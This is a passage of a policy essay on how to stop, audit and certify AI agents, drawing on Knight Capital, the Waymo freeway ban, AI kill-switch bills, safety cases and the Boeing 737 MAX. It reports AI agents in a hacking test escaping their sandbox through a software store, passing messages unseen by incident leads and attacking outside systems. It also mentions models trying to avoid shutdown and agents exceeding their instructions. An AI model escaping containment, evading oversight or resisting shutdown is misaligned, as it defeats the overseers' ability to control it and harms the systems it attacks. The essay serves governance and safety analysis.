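Senior staff saw a large position building in one of the firm's accounts at the opening. Their monitoring screen had no automatic alerts, didn't show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians tried to find the fault while the orders kept going out. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

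When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares, all by mistake. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million for each minute of trading. Knight, which had by then merged with a rival, settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

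### The market access rule

The law already covered Knight's failure. The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. The rule requires a broker to have automatic controls that block orders above a pre-set limit on credit or capital, and orders that look like mistakes or duplicates. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. The case against Knight was the SEC's first under the rule, according to its announcement (2013).

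Knight had limits, but many of them were not connected to anything. The account that filled up on 1 August had a limit of $2 million. If the positions grew at an even rate, they passed that limit almost at once:

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

A limit that low might have tripped on ordinary busy mornings, but even a $100 million limit linked to the order system would have stopped the trading in about 40 seconds. Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

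The annual certificate did not help. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive hadn't noticed. The underlying reviews were a more serious weakness, because staff had listed Knight's existing controls and checked that they worked without asking what would happen if the order program itself went wrong.

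An automatic limit suits trading because a single number, the money at risk, captures most of the harm. No single number does this for agents, so a deployer would have to choose what to count, such as deletions, spending, failed logins or connections to unfamiliar servers, before knowing how the agent will fail. The rule's requirement for limits "in the aggregate" does apply to agents, however. About 700 agents took part in the July 2026 breach, and investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, an average of 25 each. Most agents would have stayed under a cap of 100 actions each, but a cap on the group's total could have tripped early.

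### Kill functions and trading halts

Since January 2018, European law has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a manual control that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. They must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Exchanges need a similar function so that they can cancel a firm's orders if the firm can't. For an AI agent, the cloud company that issued its passwords could play the exchange's role.

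The European function cancels only orders that have not yet gone through. It would have ended Knight's losses sooner but left the firm with the trades it had already made. It also depends on someone realising that it is needed. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a warning about the rest, and Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million, partly because its automatic controls should have blocked more.

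Exchanges also halt trading themselves, whoever is at fault. The pauses the SEC approved in June 2010 did not apply in the first fifteen minutes of the day, so they did not cover the first third of Knight's error. From April 2013, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down replaced them. It sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5% or 10% either way, and blocks trades outside it. If the price is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

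There is good evidence that a short halt can work. During the Flash Crash of May 2010, the Chicago futures exchange automatically paused trading in its main share-index contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling, because the pause applied only to the futures.

Trading halts can also make things worse. On 24 August 2015 the American price bands caused nearly 1,300 halts in 471 shares and funds. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders could not price a fund whose holdings were halted. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused its whole stock market after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. It had to suspend the rule after four trading days. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the second limit. Four market-wide halts in the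 United States in March 2020 went more smoothly, and a group led by the exchanges found no significant rush to sell before them. On balance, the evidence favours brief halts with a clear way to restart, and counts against several simultaneous halts in linked markets.

### California's freeway ban on Waymo

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get round police who were holding back traffic. The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. It could issue the order without going to court first. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applied to both Waymo's commercial service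 and its driverless testing, but let the cars continue on city streets.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, even in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A state order can therefore have national effects if a company uses the same software everywhere.

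Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, so California acted on near misses. The DMV limited its order to the roads where the failure had occurred. One objection is that the ban may put passengers into more dangerous cars. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported in November, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. That figure is an average over all roads, so it is weak evidence about the risk to people repairing a freeway at night.

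Return-to-service conditions are those an operator must meet before a stopped system may run again. The DMV's condition requires Waymo to demonstrate effective corrective action. This puts the burden of proof on the company but leaves the department to judge what is effective.

Waymo's return to freeways earlier in the year shows why the proof matters. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May because of trouble with construction zones (SFist, 2026), and the DMV says restrictions and corrective actions followed the May incidents. The cars began a gradual return on 29 July in Phoenix, with Miami, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Less than four months later, the same kind of failure happened again. The software changes may have dealt with the construction zones Waymo had seen in May, but not with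 enough others.

### Who could order an AI model to stop

The United States has already used export control law, which was meant for other purposes, to stop AI models once. In June 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let users find and exploit security flaws. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality at login, so it suspended the models for everyone. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls later that month.

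The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a power to stop AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The sponsor's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach, so this was another proposal drafted before the news. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that would each have cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. They would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. Violations would carry penalties of up to $2 million a day.

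The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that at least one of the following had occurred:

- the system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it acted in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage
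- it concealed what it was doing from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it escaped control, for example by pursuing a goal nobody had given it

The company would have to obey at once, preserve the model and its records, and warn users. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day. The bill doesn't say what a company must show to have an order lifted.

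*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the July breach and the trouble with Anthropic's models. The bill's text fits neither case well. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but the bill doesn't settle the point. In Anthropic's case, researchers had found a weakness before any of the events the bill lists occurred, so the Secretary could not have issued an order.

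The European Commission can already require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, while a recall also covers those who already have it. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the company and accept binding commitments instead. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin, told Soares that a provider could answer a restriction by saying it had switched to a different model. Pandit suggested that regulators should specify narrower measures, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. That would resemble California's order, which removed one setting rather than the whole service.

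On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

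| Power | Who decides | What they must find | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's vehicle permits | DMV | Imminent hazard to public safety | In force, used on Waymo |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | In force, no known use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | That a listed incident has occurred | Not enacted |
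| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, on the Commerce Department's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Draft, under revision |

Safety advocates disliked the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would not have to defer to the department's view and would have to weigh the harm a ban would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks, so a dangerous model might become harder to block than it is today. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had called in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* for the government to have powers beyond existing law to block models. Anthropic has since said it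 will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state law.

There is a reasonable case for involving a court, as a safeguard against a government using a stop order to punish a company it dislikes. The June controls cut off every user of two models under a law that was not written for that purpose. If a model has not yet gone on sale and the company must wait for the ruling, a delay of some days does little harm. Delay is a stronger objection when the model is already in use. The Kill Switch Act handles that case better because the order takes effect first and a court reviews it afterwards.

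None of these powers would stop an agent in the middle of an attack. California took days to act against Waymo, but Knight lost its $460 million in 45 minutes. An order is more useful for keeping a system off until someone has repaired it.

### Why an agent is harder to stop than a car

A regulator can count the aircraft it grounds, but a model is a file that can run in thousands of places at once, so shutting down some copies may not stop the rest. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped together on 12 July, but others carried on until the next day. OpenAI missed a version of its research model when it shut down that model family. If a developer has published a model for anyone to download, as with the Chinese model that Hugging Face's staff used, no order can recall the copies. An agent may also have copied passwords or files to other companies' servers, where they remain usable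 after it stops. Stopping an agent fully therefore includes cancelling every credential it held or could have seen.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself do harm. Suppose the shop's agent is refunding a thousand customers for a faulty product, sending each payment and then marking the order as refunded. If the engineer cuts its access between those two steps, the next agent may pay the same customer twice. Databases avoid this by applying linked changes either all together or not at all, but agents often work across several companies' systems, where nothing enforces that. A deployer therefore needs an orderly stop, which lets the agent finish or undo the current step, and an immediate stop for an agent that is doing damage. Choosing between them can be hard, and a choice programmed in advance can still go wrong, as it did when the Cruise taxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped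 underneath.

Stopping an agent may disrupt other services that depend on it. Passengers on a grounded aircraft can usually take another flight, but thousands of firms may rely on one AI model to answer customers, check payments and write code. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses. Under the bill, officials would consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model, disable one of its abilities or move dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. A backup is only useful if somebody has tested it, and an earlier version may share the fault. An authority will be more reluctant to order a complete stop when more services depend on the model, so it would probably use partial measures.

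An unreleased model has no customers, so switching it off avoids most of these difficulties, but the law on ordering this is the least certain. The Kill Switch Act excludes testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's powers apply before a model goes on sale. An authority that wanted to stop OpenAI's research model in July could have had less legal power over it than over a released model.

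In controlled tests some models have tried to avoid being shut down, so a stop control should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

### The pauses of September 2026

The clearest stops to advanced AI development in 2026 were voluntary. In mid-September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argued in an essay for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Soares reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised to bring the leading developers together to discuss the pace of the technology.

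OpenAI halted training on 26 September while it was reviewing incidents in which agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites, according to Ortutay. Two days later it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Together, these steps were a much stronger reaction than in June, when staff let a test continue after an alert. By November the public was using a later model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra.

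A voluntary pause has advantages because the company knows its own systems, can act the same day and needs no legal finding. The company can also stop training, which neither the House bill nor Anthropic's draft was mainly written to do. But it alone decides when the problem is solved, and its rivals may be catching up in the meantime. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July after repairing one flaw, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

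A regulator's approval would not necessarily have prevented that, since Waymo's cars had approval and still drove into construction zones. A useful condition for return to service would be a test that tries to cause the original failure in several ways, including ones the engineers have not fixed. OpenAI could have given a small group of its agents the same impossible tasks, under close watch and without access to a real network, and checked whether they still looked for a way out. It could then have increased the number of agents in steps, as Waymo did when it reopened its freeway service city by city, with a limit agreed in advance at which all the agents would stop again.

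## Assurance by audit, certification and attestation

Before a stopped system runs again, somebody has to judge whether it is safe enough. The same question arises before a new system starts and at intervals while it runs. There are five main ways of answering it:

| Form | Who checks | Against what | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The company's own staff | The company's rules | Its managers |
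| Outside audit | An independent firm | A stated standard, sometimes the company's own | Usually nobody, though the auditor can publish a bad report |
| Certification before use | An authority, or people it authorises | Published rules | The authority |
| Executive's attestation | A named executive, who signs | A statement set by law | The executive, by not signing |
| Safety case | The company argues, and a regulator or other reviewer tests the argument | A claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use | The regulator, if the law requires its acceptance |

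Internal reviewers know the system best and can check it every day. American banks, for example, assign model validation to staff who did not build the model. But internal reviewers can only advise their managers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

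An outside auditor can be blunter, but can only check the company against the standard chosen for the audit. If the online shop's policy is to back up its orders every night, and it does so, the auditor will report full compliance even if the only backup is in the cloud account that the agent can wipe.

Certification lets an authority refuse a product before it endangers anyone. It suits products that change little once in use. An agent's certificate would soon no longer match the system in use, because the developer may update the model every few weeks and a shop that uses the agent can change its tools in an afternoon.

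Attestation makes one person answerable. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts. Executives who wilfully sign a false certificate can go to prison for up to 20 years, so they have a strong reason to ask staff for evidence. But signing does not in itself give an executive any new knowledge. Knight Capital's chief executive signed a certificate about the firm's trading controls five months before they failed.

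### The safety case

In a safety case, a company makes a main claim, divides it into smaller ones, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. The company has to show that the system is safe, rather than leave an inspector to find faults. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator can't run a platform until the safety regulator has accepted its case.

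A safety case for the hacking tests that OpenAI restarted on 7 July might have claimed that no agent could attack an outside system. That claim would have depended on three others: that the sandbox blocked internet access, that the software store offered no way around the block, and that staff would stop any agent that got out. The warnings in May and June were evidence against the last two. A reviewer who asked what had changed since then would have learned that OpenAI had repaired one flaw but kept the same software.

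In 2024 the researcher Joshua Clymer and three colleagues sorted the possible safety arguments for advanced AI into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause the harm in question, that controls would prevent it, that the model can be trusted not to try, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for the model. The first argument gets weaker as models improve. OpenAI could not use that argument for a test meant to measure how well models could hack, so it had to rely on its controls.

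Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, a year after BAE Systems completed a safety case for the type. An inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case missed the danger and was full of errors. The people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for decades, and they set out to document this rather than test it. The value of a safety case therefore depends on how well its reviewers try to refute it.

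### How the 737 MAX passed certification

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known test of delegated assurance, in which an authority lets a company check its own product on the authority's behalf. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner. American law lets it delegate the work, and since 2009 a unit of Boeing employees has carried out checks in the FAA's name. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised the unit's roughly 1,500 members. The FAA eventually delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to the unit. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year.

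The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. It used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. Boeing first designed MCAS to act at high speed and to move the surface by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. If the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS could act repeatedly.

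Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds. If Boeing had chosen "catastrophic", the rules would have prohibited MCAS from depending on a single sensor.

The FAA agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted to federal prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training crews needed. That group did not know that MCAS could now act at low speed. According to a House committee's investigation, 39% of the delegated unit's members who answered a 2016 Boeing survey said they had felt undue pressure.

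On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor reading had made MCAS push the nose down more than twenty times. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, when a third pilot in the cockpit suggested cutting power to the motor that moved the tail surface. The crew did so and survived, but they didn't mention it in their report.

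Delegation explains the first crash better than the second. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway tail surface and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for much the same reason, killing 157 people and bringing the total death toll to 346. By then the FAA knew about MCAS and had the power to ground the fleet, but it had accepted the risk for a few months.

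### The grounding and the reforms

The American grounding lasted 20 months, from 13 March 2019 to 18 November 2020. The FAA's main conditions for return were:

- new software that compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never overpowers the pilot
- a working alert when the two sensors disagree
- wider separation of some of the wiring that controls the tail
- simulator training for pilots
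- a sensor test and a test flight for each stored aircraft

Regulators elsewhere had largely relied on the FAA's original approval. This time the European and Canadian authorities carried out their own reviews and cleared the aircraft two months after the FAA did. The FAA also began doing the final inspection of each new MAX itself, a job previously done by Boeing's employees.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people who act on its behalf inside a manufacturer, and it can fine a company that interferes with their work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical feature, it must check the assumptions about pilots' reactions that the feature relies on. Each of these provisions addresses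 a specific failure in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX.

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Everyone survived. The NTSB found that Boeing's workers had opened the panel in the factory to repair rivets and closed it without its four retaining bolts. Nobody had recorded the work, so no inspector knew to check it. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and listed the FAA's ineffective audits and enforcement as a contributing cause.

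The blowout resulted from a mistake in assembly, which the 2020 law hardly addressed, so it does not show that the reform of design approval had failed. Later findings reflect worse on the reform. In February 2024 an expert panel established by the law found that employees still had reason to fear retaliation. The FAA's audit of the MAX factory that winter covered 89 parts of the production process, and Boeing failed 33 of them, according to the New York Times. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve an aircraft that the member judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. This pressure came three years after Congress had made such interference punishable.

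The FAA now reviews designs more strictly. At the end of 2025 it had still not certified two further versions of the MAX, years after Boeing had hoped to deliver them. But in the same month that it proposed the fines, it let Boeing resume final inspections of some new aircraft. Delegation continues because neither the FAA nor Boeing can do without it, so the FAA has to supervise it well.

### The White House Accord

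A developer of AI agents usually has more freedom than Boeing had, because no authority has delegated the checking to it or can withdraw that permission. President Trump and six companies tried to strengthen the checks without changing this. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with four layers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

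- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including measures to stop it hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls independently
- a committee of independent directors that receives all these reports and makes sure the company acts on them

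The fourth layer is the most useful addition. At OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents did not know that agents were passing messages through the software store, although other staff did. An auditor who reports to independent directors can tell them about problems that managers have not heard of or prefer to ignore. But directors also want the company to succeed, and nobody outside the company can refuse a model under the accord.

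The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, so the first auditors may have no common standard to apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Amodei's description seems more accurate. About two months later, the government's Super Intelligence Force gave the leading developers until the end of the year to hire the outside auditors they had promised.

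### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require outside safety audits of frontier AI developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the requirement begins on 1 January 2028 and covers companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check that it complies with the law's framework requirements.

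*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. This is useful because a company can easily publish a promise and forget it. But because the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a company's first violation of its own framework and $3 million for later ones, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise little and keep the wording vague.

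The July 2026 breach would have been a hard case for this kind of audit. The framework must cover risks from models that a company uses internally, so an auditor could have examined OpenAI's precautions. But the auditor could still have found full compliance if the framework had not identified the software store as a way out. An annual audit would probably have missed the whole episode, because only nine weeks passed between the first known warning and the intrusion.

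Officials will receive only a redacted copy of the audit report. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gave them only a redacted copy even on request. Developers have real secrets to protect, but a regulator can't judge whether a deletion is justified without seeing the deleted text.

### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), would add a second kind of check. Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, has since revised the bill, so some terms may have changed. Under the July text, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit much like Illinois's. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which would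 make it harder to pass the audit with a vague framework.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also require companies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending to have a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, which a compliance auditor does not have to do. It would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not see the findings first and soften them. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

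The bill's weak point is its test for approving a model. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If that means simply weighing expected dollars gained against expected dollars lost, a model expected to bring $5 billion in benefits would pass even if it were certain to cause one disaster costing $1 billion. The FAA's guidance for airliners instead limits catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours, however useful the aircraft. Nobody can measure an agent's risk that finely, so a numerical limit would be hard to apply. But the bill would also require safety specialists to estimate a product's benefits, which they are poorly placed to do.

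A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. It would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster, since few firms would otherwise risk a claim larger than their whole business. But the threat of losing the licence would then be verifiers' main reason to be careful, so the scheme would depend heavily on whether the Under Secretary was willing to revoke one.

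The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists limits of 45 days for a provisional order and 90 days for a final one. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill clearly covers models still in development, such as the research model behind the July breach. However, the Secretary would have to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

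Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the largest developers would probably not have to hire a verifier before mid-2028. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and these developers would have a further year to hire a verifier once one was licensed and available. The bill would also override state laws on the same subject, including the Illinois audits due to start in 2028. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to overriding state laws and to the lack of a route for whistleblowers to report violations.

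Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to add explicit rules on containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that he told an audience on 24 August that the bill only assumes such measures. Specific rules would prevent a developer from leaving containment out of its framework. But a detailed technical rule can become obsolete or fail to address the actual risk. OpenAI could have complied with a rule against direct internet access and its agents could still have escaped, because they got out through a store they were allowed to use. A better rule would require an outsider to try to escape from the environment before each major test, and again after any repair.

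### Standards for agents

Unlike the bills above, which deal with developers, the Stop Rogue AI Act deals mainly with deployers. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 3 September. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the act would give NIST, the US standards body, a year to write standards for using agents securely. The standards would cover how to evaluate agents, verify their actions and keep tamper-proof logs. A deployer would also maintain an up-to-date list of all its agents. The shop with three agents on one password would not meet this requirement if it could not tell the agents apart.

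Most organisations could ignore the standards, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts, including many large suppliers, to meet them. Several security companies support the bill, and they may also expect to sell products that help customers comply. Sabin also describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner under which the Federal Trade Commission would create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. The two bills would work better together, because these bodies could check companies against the standards.

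NIST had started work on agents before either bill. In January 2026 it asked industry how to secure them, and in February it published a paper on giving them their own identities and permissions. Its voluntary programme supports common technical protocols and security research. The programme could produce good tests, but NIST is not a regulator and can't refuse an agent that fails them.

European standards carry more legal weight, because a system that follows a standard approved under the AI Act is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the main ones. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025, which was one reason legislators postponed the duties on high-risk systems. The standards are for AI systems in general, so they may not answer questions specific to agents, such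 as how to record permission when one agent passes work to another.

For most high-risk uses, European certification rules allow the provider to assess its own system and sign a declaration that it complies, without an outside examiner. This resembles an executive's attestation more than an aircraft certificate. Authorities can still demand the evidence and withdraw the product later.

No American or European law yet requires an authority's approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model. The closest equivalent was improvised in June 2026, when the Trump administration restricted two of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this a de facto licensing scheme. There was no published standard for models to meet, and delaying a release would not have prevented an accident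 during internal testing.

| Scheme | Who checks | Against what | Who can refuse or stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal team, outside auditor and directors | Whether the company's controls work | The company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside auditor | The law's framework requirements | Nobody on the strength of the audit, but the state can seek penalties |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Outside auditor | The company's framework | Nobody on the strength of the audit, but officials can seek penalties and court orders |
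| FRONTIER Act, verification | Licensed verifier | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, if the risk is imminent |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody specified for most deployers | NIST standards | Possibly federal agencies, as customers |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | The provider | The Act's requirements | National authorities, after release |

### Who picks and pays the auditor

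A company normally chooses and pays whoever checks it. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing a valuable client if it reported honestly. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and created a body to inspect auditors.

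The best evidence on how auditors should be paid comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 factories over two years. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than the rest to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to measure than an agent's safety, so an AI auditor has more room to be lenient without lying.

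Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act goes as far. Both let the developer choose its annual auditor, but they forbid either company to have a financial interest in the other and ban payment that depends on the result. Even so, an auditor can still lose the next year's contract. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would need to prove their independence from the industry to get a licence, though the developer would still choose among them. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much as the researchers in Gujarat had measurements repeated. Random assignment might be impractical with few qualified firms, but an authority could at least set the fees and approve each choice.

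The FRONTIER Act would give auditors and verifiers a right of access to a developer's records, systems and staff. The developer could make auditors work on its premises and restrict their notes, but it could impose only narrow security rules on verifiers. Verifiers would also have to report any serious limit on what they saw. METR and Redwood Research had no such right of access when they examined the July breach.

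A right to interview staff is of little use if they are afraid to speak. On 9 October 2026, ten days after signing the accord, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

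The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety at the company.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company needs rules on confidential information even when the recipient is a trusted evaluator, and an employee can break those rules with good intentions. But if nobody outside can see which information was involved, other employees may decide that telling evaluators nothing is safest. Outside access can be very productive. Later that month, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that testers with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring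 of its own agents.

Whistleblower law covers only part of this problem. From January 2027, the Illinois law will protect staff who work on serious safety incidents if they disclose a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who explains to an evaluator how a monitoring system works may be disclosing neither. A legal right for auditors to question staff would cover such conversations more directly, because an employee who answered would be helping the company meet a legal duty. The company could still discipline someone who disclosed more than the auditor needed, but it would have to show what the limit was.

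## Who answers for what an agent does

A good audit can show that a company controlled its agent badly, but it can't determine who must compensate the people the agent harmed, or which company a regulator can hold to account when several built and ran it.

### Causing harm, paying for it and answering to a regulator

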